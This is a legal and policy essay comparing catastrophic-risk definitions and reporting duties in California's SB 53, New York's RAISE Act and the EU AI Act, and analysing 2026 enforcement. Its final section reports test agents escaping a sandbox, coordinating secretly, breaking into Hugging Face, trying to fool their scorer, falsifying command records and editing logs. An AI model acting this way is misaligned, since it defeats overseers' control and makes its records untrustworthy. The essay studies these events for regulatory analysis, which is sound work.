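The Act uses "foreseeable and material" as its likelihood test but does not define either word. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model will help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. That is an average of 100 deaths a year. The developer might leave this risk out as too remote if "material" refers only to likelihood, but the risk plainly qualifies if the word also covers severity. The mining regulators tell operators that they may exclude "extremely unlikely" events, whereas a California developer has to choose its own reading.

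A model can "materially contribute" to a harm without being its main cause. Solving the one problem that had kept a terrorist from finishing a weapon would be enough, for example. But the Act excludes risks from information that people can already find in a "substantially similar form", unless the other source is also a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot use the exclusion on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives out similar information. The exclusion fits the expert group's advice to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what search engines and other technologies already make possible.

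How much this excludes depends on what counts as a similar form. A weapon recipe might be scattered across 200 scientific papers that few people could find and combine. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, points out that a model can combine such information and guide the user through it, while a search engine only shows where to look. On that reasoning, the scattered papers would not be similar enough to a model's assembled recipe for the exclusion to apply.

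The Act also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving a model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property. Otherwise, bad news about a large company could cause a loss large enough to meet the $1 billion threshold.

The test requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and it counts both equally. A cyberattack that hurts nobody can also qualify under the alternative threshold of $1 billion in damage. The single-incident requirement is harder to apply because the Act does not define an incident. If someone uses a model's help to poison the water in ten towns over two months, a court could treat this as one incident or ten. Deaths from clearly separate incidents do not count together.

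The list of events leaves out many accidents. Suppose a frontier model controlling part of a chemical plant misreads a sensor and causes a release that kills 60 people. The model has not helped anyone with a weapon or escaped anyone's control, and an honest mistake by a human operator would not be murder or assault. The risk of such accidents therefore seems to fall outside the definition, although preventing them is the main purpose of the chemical safety laws. In its findings at the start of the Act, the legislature mentions "malfunctions" as well as malicious uses. British offshore law has a final clause for serious accidents not on its list, but in California an event must be on the list and also reach the number.

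### Where the number came from

SB 53 replaced a more ambitious bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, used the words "mass casualties" without defining them. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

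The following year's bills set numerical thresholds. A second analysis titled *SB 53*, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) published that July, gives the threshold as more than 100 people. New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, with a threshold of 100 or more, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. California changed its number to 50 on 5 September 2025, and New York adopted the same wording in March 2026.

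| Version | People killed or seriously injured | Property damage | Events that count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | "mass casualties" | at least $500 million | Listed kinds, including a series of cyberattacks, and other harms of comparable severity |
| SB 53, July 2025 | more than 100 | more than $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct, of a listed kind |
| RAISE, as first passed | 100 or more | at least $1 billion | Listed kinds |
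| SB 53 as enacted, and RAISE as amended | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | A single incident of a listed kind |

Nobody involved seems to have publicly explained the choice of 50. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, had questioned the earlier figure at a hearing: "I don't know where you'd get a hundred?" Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies had to understand the consequences of large-scale events, and added, "We had to pick a number." When the newspaper asked why legislators had made the late amendments and who had proposed them, a spokesperson said the staff could not answer. The committee's September analysis describes the new threshold but gives no reason for it. HSE's guideline in Britain also uses 50, but it counts only deaths, and Wiener's office did not cite it as the source.

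The change from 100 to 50 probably made little difference to what developers have to assess. In the older regimes, the severity threshold helps decide who has special duties. California uses computing power and revenue for that, so the number only determines which risks those developers must consider. A developer that thinks its model could help someone release a nerve agent can hardly predict whether the attack would harm 60 people or 110. The number matters more after an event, when investigators can count the victims.

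Other amendments narrowed the definition much more, although the bill also halved the number of victims required. The July version counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have made it easier to count the victims in the ten poisoned towns together. It also covered a model that could "assist in a cyberattack", while the final Act covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

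### What developers must do

| Duty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise catastrophic risk assessments in that report | No | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it yearly | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models inside the company | No | Yes, normally every three months |
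| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous channel |
| Pay civil penalties for violations | No | Up to $1 million each |

The main document is the framework, which must describe how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, protects unreleased models from theft, and uses outside assessors. The Act sets no minimum standard for any of these. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes if it explains the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General read the unredacted version on request, but SB 53 contains no such right.

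The summaries about internal use cover risks that rules on releases would miss. A company may use a powerful model in its own research for months before selling it, and the model could escape or cause harm during that time. Companies send the summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential.

Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. In a forum discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader objected that this rule gives companies a reason to avoid the subject. The author replied that large developers cannot stay silent because they must publish their frameworks and assessments. That answers the objection for formal documents, but an executive giving an interview may still find it safer to avoid the subject.

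A "critical safety incident" has its own definition, with four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine what it does), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

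The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The July version required developers to report any theft of weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief with full control of a model can train the refusals away. Under the final wording, the developer need not report a theft until it has led to an injury, so an authority could learn of a stolen model only after someone had used it to hurt people. The 24-hour rule does not change this, because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. Deception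 by a model is the only category of critical safety incident that clearly includes near misses.

The employee protections use the same 50-person test. They cover staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but not contractors. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, to the authorities or certain colleagues. An engineer who found a danger to 30 people could not rely on the catastrophic risk ground, and would need to show a breach or use California's general whistleblower law.

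Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that hides an incident breaks the law but does not face these penalties. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue that a frontier developer needs to count as large. The law penalises missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow the framework, but not deaths. Victims would have to sue under other laws. The San Francisco Public Press's calculation that a $1 million penalty for an event with 50 victims comes to $20,000 a life is therefore misleading.

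Unlike a British chemical inspector, who can shut operations down, no official can use SB 53 to stop the training or release of a model, even after reading an alarming summary. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government.

### Who decides that a model is dangerous

Computing power determines whether SB 53 covers a model, but the developer decides whether the model poses a catastrophic risk. The developer must describe in its framework the thresholds it uses to make that decision. One threshold might be the ability to guide a biology student through growing a dangerous virus. The developer chooses which ability to test, designs the test, interprets the result and selects the precautions.

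This was deliberate. At the July 2025 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Bauer-Kahan said that companies "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would have to publish and follow them. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce argued against mandatory audits at the same hearing, saying that no one understands the technology better than its developers. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who supported the bill, said he had never seen a technology that the people building it understood less well.

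Both may be right, because a developer can know more than any outsider and still know too little to set a safe threshold. The developer's greater knowledge is a good reason to let it propose the threshold, but does little to justify leaving that threshold unchecked.

The penalties also encourage companies to promise less, because a company can be fined for skipping a test only if it promised to run it. If a new model is about to cross a threshold, the developer may raise the threshold without permission, although it must publish its reasons within 30 days and would have to defend the change in public.

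On 1 September 2026, for example, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The level comes from OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, and SB 53 gave no state official a role in deciding whether Astra met it. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers, with restrictions on its cyber capabilities.

The classification is some evidence that a developer will put its own product in the top class even when this brings restrictions and unwelcome attention. It is much weaker evidence that developers classify their other models correctly. The public hears about a high rating, but a dangerous model rated too low looks like any other model until something goes wrong, which was also the problem with Boeing's rating of MCAS.

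### What New York and Illinois add

New York's lawmakers replaced much of the RAISE Act with California's text. The amended bill on the New York State Senate website has the same test of more than fifty people in a single incident. It also adopts California's computing-power and revenue thresholds, according to the law firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

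New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Business groups in California complained that a developer might not know all the facts even after 15 days. But California lets developers amend their first report, and an early, incomplete warning is more useful to the authorities while they can still prevent further harm.

New York is also creating an office for the Act within its Department of Financial Services. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, an insurance industry guide, says the office may adopt rules to implement the law. The office might use that power to explain what "material" means or when several attacks count as a single incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has a much narrower power to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard. New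 York's office could become the first state body with staff who specialise in reading these frameworks, depending on whom it hires.

Illinois's law, SB 315, adds independent audits. California's bill would also have required yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give a new profession time to develop, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. The California audits would have checked whether a developer followed its own framework. Such an audit can reveal that a company skipped a test or ignored the result, but it cannot correct a threshold that was too high from the start unless the auditor may also question the framework.

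### Four invented events

Catastrophic risk concerns future events, so a developer has to decide in advance whether a possible event would qualify. The reporting duty applies after an event and uses a separate definition, that of a critical safety incident. These four hypothetical events involve frontier models and less than $1 billion in property damage.

| Event | Would the harm meet the definition of catastrophic risk? | Would the developer have to report it? |
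| --- | --- | --- |
| A model gives expert help with a nerve agent, and the attack kills or seriously injures 60 people | Yes | Yes |
| The same kind of attack kills 30 people and seriously injures nobody else | No | Probably not |
| Criminals direct a model in a cyberattack on hospitals, and 60 patients die | No | No |
| A model escapes its developer's control and harms nobody | No | Only if it used deception and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |

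The nerve agent attack qualifies if the risk was foreseeable and material, the model's help mattered, and the attackers could not have found similar instructions elsewhere. In addition, at least 51 of the 60 victims must have died or been seriously injured. If 40 were seriously injured and the other 20 went home from hospital the same day, the attack would not qualify.

The attack that kills 30 people is too small to meet the fifty-person test, although the model did exactly the same thing as in the larger attack. The death toll may have been lower only by chance, because the wind changed or the train was half empty. A sensible developer would treat the attack as proof that its model could contribute to a larger one, and revise its risk assessment. Yet the Act probably does not require a report, because the harm did not reach the level of a catastrophic risk. If the same 30 people had died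 because the developer lost control of a model, the developer would have to report the deaths, since a loss of control must be reported if it injures even one person.

The 60 deaths in the hospital attack exceed the threshold, but people directed the model throughout, and the definition covers a cyberattack only when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If the criminals had given the model one instruction and left it to work unsupervised, the same attack could have qualified. Between those extremes, a developer would have to decide how much supervision by a criminal is "meaningful". The rule makes sense for someone worried about machines that act alone, but the harm to the patients is the same either way. A model that lets five criminals do the work of fifty may be dangerous because it follows their orders so well.

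The escaped model has caused no harm, so the escape is not a catastrophe. It may still reveal a catastrophic risk that the developer should assess, because evading control is on the list and the next escape could be worse. The developer's duty to report the escape depends on how the model got out. If the model disguised its activity from the company's monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer has 15 days to report it. If the model found an unprotected internet connection and used it openly, the developer has no duty to report the escape as an incident. The developer might mention it in its next summary of internal risks, up to three months later or on another reasonable schedule it has chosen.

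## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose AI models pose "systemic risk", which covers deadly accidents and damage to elections or the economy. Unlike California's law, the Act does not define this risk by the number of people killed or injured in a single incident. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later.

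### A definition without a death toll

The definition is in Article 3(65), which an annotated copy of the Act, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, reproduces. A systemic risk has three features:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which are models that can do a wide range of different tasks.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
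- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies that build products on a model and on to their customers.

The definition therefore uses "significant" as its severity threshold and "reasonably foreseeable" as its likelihood test, without putting a number on either. It does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so harm that builds up over many events can count.

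The third feature fits some dangers better than others. If 5,000 companies build their software on one model, a flaw in it spreads to all their customers. A weapon that one terrorist builds with advice taken directly from the model less obviously spreads across the value chain. Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, leaves little doubt that legislators meant to include such cases. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that recitals are not binding but help to interpret the articles.

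*Recital 110* of the AI Act lists systemic risks that include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also mentions help with weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, and a model's capacity to control physical systems. A model that misread a sensor and caused a fatal release at a chemical plant could therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act, although the same accident seems to fall outside California's definition.

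The Act's category of systemic risk is so broad that it does not depend on whether an attack kills 49 people or 51. But it also puts false news stories in the same class as nerve agents, and the word "significant" is little help to a company deciding which to work on first.

The category also changes as the technology advances. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Act describe systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from other models with an equivalent impact. Ten tonnes of chlorine is as dangerous now as it was in 1982, and the chemical rules still cover a site that holds it. A model that could help someone make a weapon in 2025 may no longer be among the most advanced by 2028, even though the arrival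 of better models does not make it any safer.

### From computing power to designation

In practice, computing power brings most models into the category. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a copy of the text as amended to July 2026, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. This is a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text uses

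6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

operations, which is just enough. With 8 trillion tokens, it would stay just below.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company that trains such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Companies normally plan training runs in advance, so a company may have to notify the Commission before the run starts.

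With its notification, the company can submit arguments that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The company bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the category. Guidelines from July 2025 tie these arguments to the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company could perhaps show that its model is good only at predicting the weather. Showing that it guards a dangerous model carefully would probably not succeed, just as a reservoir owner cannot escape designation by showing that the dam is sound.

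The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for the category or poses a concrete risk at EU level. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has two weeks to process a complete alert, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025).

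The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act when making these designations. They include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the computing power used, the model's types of input and output, its benchmark results, its autonomy, and its reach. The law presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Kierans and colleagues complain that it is otherwise unclear what would lead the Commission to designate a model.

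These criteria measure how capable and widespread a model is, not how likely a disaster is or how many people it would kill. Capability and reach are easier to check. A contract-drafting model with 10,000 business users could have little capacity to hurt anyone, while a biology model with 50 users could be very dangerous. The Commission has to weigh the other criteria to tell such models apart, and the Act does not fix the weight of each criterion.

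A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only if it gives detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the company must wait another six months before asking again.

The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law. Its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. Raising it would spare small developers a lot of paperwork. It could also release existing models from the presumption even if they were unchanged.

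### What happened when MetLife challenged its designation

In the best-known court case on designating systemic risk, the American insurer MetLife sued the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior regulators that Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. The Council can designate a financial company that is not a bank if the company's "material financial distress" could threaten the stability of the US financial system. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company under stricter rules. The Council had designated MetLife in December 2014.

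In *MetLife v Financial Stability Oversight Council*, decided in March 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck down the Council's designation of MetLife. In guidance from 2012, the Council had committed to considering how vulnerable a company was to distress. When it assessed MetLife, it assumed the company was in distress and studied only the consequences. Agencies may change their policies, but they have to acknowledge and explain the change, and the Council had denied changing its policy.

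The judge also faulted the Council for failing to estimate what losses other firms would suffer if MetLife got into trouble, or to show how those losses would destabilise the market. The judge's last criticism was that the Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The company had argued that this cost could itself make distress more likely.

The government appealed, then dropped the case in January 2018, after a change of administration, so no higher court ruled on whether the judge was right. In 2019 the Council promised to assess a company's likelihood of distress and compare costs with benefits before designating it. In November 2023, under another administration, the Council withdrew both commitments, arguing that the statute required neither and directed it to assume distress.

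The 2023 position resembles English reservoir law, which assumes that the dam has failed. Assuming failure is reasonable for a company that looks sound, since large insurers rarely fail and an estimate of how often they do would rest on very few cases. But the spread of losses through a financial market is much harder to predict than a flood, and the judge's complaint about the consequences would still apply even if nobody had to assess the likelihood of failure.

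*MetLife* does not bind European courts. It also does not establish that every designation needs an estimate of likelihood, because the judge was holding the Council to its own guidance. A company challenging a designation under the AI Act would be in a weaker position, because Annex XIII does not require the Commission to predict a disaster or estimate its cost. The company could still argue that the Commission had misjudged the model's capabilities, or that the burden was disproportionate, which is a general ground for challenging EU decisions. It would have little to argue about if its model had plainly used more than 10²⁵ operations. A fixed threshold may be crude, but it avoids most of the dispute that defeated the MetLife designation.

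### Four duties and a voluntary code

Article 55 gives the provider of a model with systemic risk (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) four extra duties. The provider must:

1. evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development as well as its sale and use
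3. report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay"
4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The article does not specify how much mitigation is enough. Much of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an article in Arabic. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out. A provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

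The Code's Safety and Security chapter reduces the long list in Recital 110 to four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model helps to cause an attack or accident with such materials.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model makes large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks possible.
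- **Harmful manipulation:** a model distorts people's decisions, for instance over a long conversation, in ways that could cause serious harm on a large scale.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their model might pose. Manipulation is the systemic risk least like a hazard in a mine or a chemical plant. If a model persuaded millions of voters with false claims, there might be no deaths, and there would be no accident site to inspect. Manipulation is also the clearest example of how much wider the European category is than California's definition, which leaves it out.

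The provider decides how much of each risk to accept. It defines tiers of risk in measurable terms, usually by what the model can do, and explains which tiers are acceptable and why. The provider must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and should not release a model if the risk exceeds its own criteria. It must also submit its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office.

This gives the provider almost as much freedom as California does, and a provider could rate its model too low, as Boeing did with MCAS. But the AI Office receives the reasoning behind the classification and can question it. How much this adds to California's approach depends on whether the AI Office has staff who can tell a good threshold from one that merely suits the provider. Before the Office's full powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40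 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

For serious incidents, the Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines. Each runs from the time the provider learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
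| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. One death is enough to require a report. Unlike in California, the theft of a model's weights is also enough, even if nobody is hurt.

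### What the Commission can do

The Commission can request documents and information and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how providers must give access to a model for these evaluations and how the Commission appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

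The Commission can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly raised the possibility of a recall when asked about OpenAI's agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first public mention of recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier said the Commission would use such measures only in extreme cases.

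These measures go well beyond California's law, but they concern the EU market. A recall would not by itself stop a company from using the model in its own laboratory in San Francisco, where the model could still escape or attack someone else's computers. The Act also lets companies release models without the kind of approval that a North Sea platform needs, so the Commission normally acts after release.

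The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

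The Commission sent the safety requests to some developers of the most advanced models, but did not name them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring of models after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, then a fine if it still does not answer.

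By October, attention had turned to incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that both companies had volunteered documents, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, summarised the report but could not confirm it. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October on loss of control and on whether people can still monitor the newest models.

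Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents that occur while a model is being developed. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If a model attacks someone during testing, its developer can argue that the Act did not yet cover the model. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from development, and Recital 110 refers to risks along a model's entire lifecycle.

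One way to reconcile these passages is to apply the exclusion until a model is released, and to make the provider answer for the model's development once it is on the market. On that reading, the Commission could demand an account of a dangerous test only after the company had put the model on the market. This would be odd for a law on systemic risk, because the law would never cover a model that proved too dangerous to sell. Still, the wording of the exclusion gives the companies a serious argument, and no EU court has settled the question.

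On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed since. She said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident is of little use if the company never notices it.

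Virkkunen said the Commission could open formal investigations but always requested information first. In late November, it was still gathering information. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use the full range of enforcement powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They noted that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much computing power a company has used. Without that capacity, the EU must rely on companies' own calculations to apply the 10²⁵ threshold.

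## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was one of the incidents that prompted the European Commission's questions to OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long computer tasks without a person directing each step) escaped from a test at OpenAI and took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems. The intrusion did not kill or injure anyone. California officials said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it.

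### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking, to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August 2026, two models took part in the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a version with safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release.

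The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet. They got around that restriction, left messages for each other on an internal system, and worked out that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke in, copied some private data and downloaded four private collections of code.

Two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports their finding that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents most often said they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the effort was wasted because the scorer did not make the check that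 the agents were trying to defeat.

### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI's two accounts give this sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission. Around this time an internal team notices this and some of the messages. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the hacking test and decide that they need not stop it. |
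| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal system. Staff discover that someone has gained administrator control of it and take it offline. |
| 7 July | Testing resumes after repairs. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack. It stops the test. |
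| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role. |

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Similarly, methane readings at Pike River had reached explosive levels before the disaster, while the company's directors were looking at injury rates. Mining rules in New South Wales require an operator to review its management plan when there is evidence that a control is failing. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the test within two days.

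Most of this sequence depends on OpenAI's own account. The company and the two research groups agreed to limit the outside investigation to the agents' behaviour, almost entirely from 7 to 13 July. The investigators did not examine the safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, disputes part of the company's account. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of the escape. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's technical report attributes the discovery to the company's own alert on 19 July.

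### Whether SB 53 covered it

The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are listed in California's definition of catastrophic risk. But the harm was far too small to meet it. There were no casualties, and nothing made public suggests damage near $1 billion. For comparison, Nvidia agreed in September to buy all of Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

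Still, OpenAI called the intrusion a "warning shot" and said that agents without proper safeguards can now take dangerous actions that nobody directed. A company that believes this has good reason to revise its assessment of catastrophic risk, even though the intrusion was not a catastrophe.

The duty to report depends on whether the event was a "critical safety incident", which has four forms in the Act.

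| Form of critical safety incident | Did the intrusion fit? |
| --- | --- |
| Access to, or theft or alteration of, a model's weights causes death or injury | No, because there were no injuries |
| A catastrophic risk comes to pass | No, because the harm was too small |
| Loss of control over a model causes death or injury | No, although OpenAI did lose control |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

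The fourth form does not require an injury, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software, not whether they would deceive the company, so the exclusion does not cover its test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that it does. The article also describes a better example of an excluded test, in which a researcher set out in April to see whether a preliminary version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, could escape from a closed system and send a message. It did both.

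The evidence of deception is mixed. In more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of those examined, agents deliberately falsified the record of what a command had done. They also tried to edit logs. But Greenblatt reports that the falsified records he and his colleagues saw were trials that were easy to notice, and that the agents' actions seemed to be aimed mostly at fooling the scorer and rarely at deceiving people. A lawyer could argue that fooling OpenAI's scorer counts as deceiving OpenAI, or that the Act means something more like lying to the staff. It is therefore reasonable to think the intrusion was not reportable, but the Act's text does not settle the question.

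### What California was told

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI sent the office a report anyway. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, which may or may not include the office. If the duty had applied from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the 15-day reporting period would have ended on 4 August.

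A report might not have told the public much. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office will not publish its first summary of them until 2027 (CalMatters, 2025). OpenAI may also have discussed the research model in its confidential summaries of risks from internal use. The public learned of the intrusion because Hugging Face detected and announced it, and OpenAI then chose to disclose its part. If a victim had not noticed such an intrusion, the company whose agents were responsible could have said nothing.

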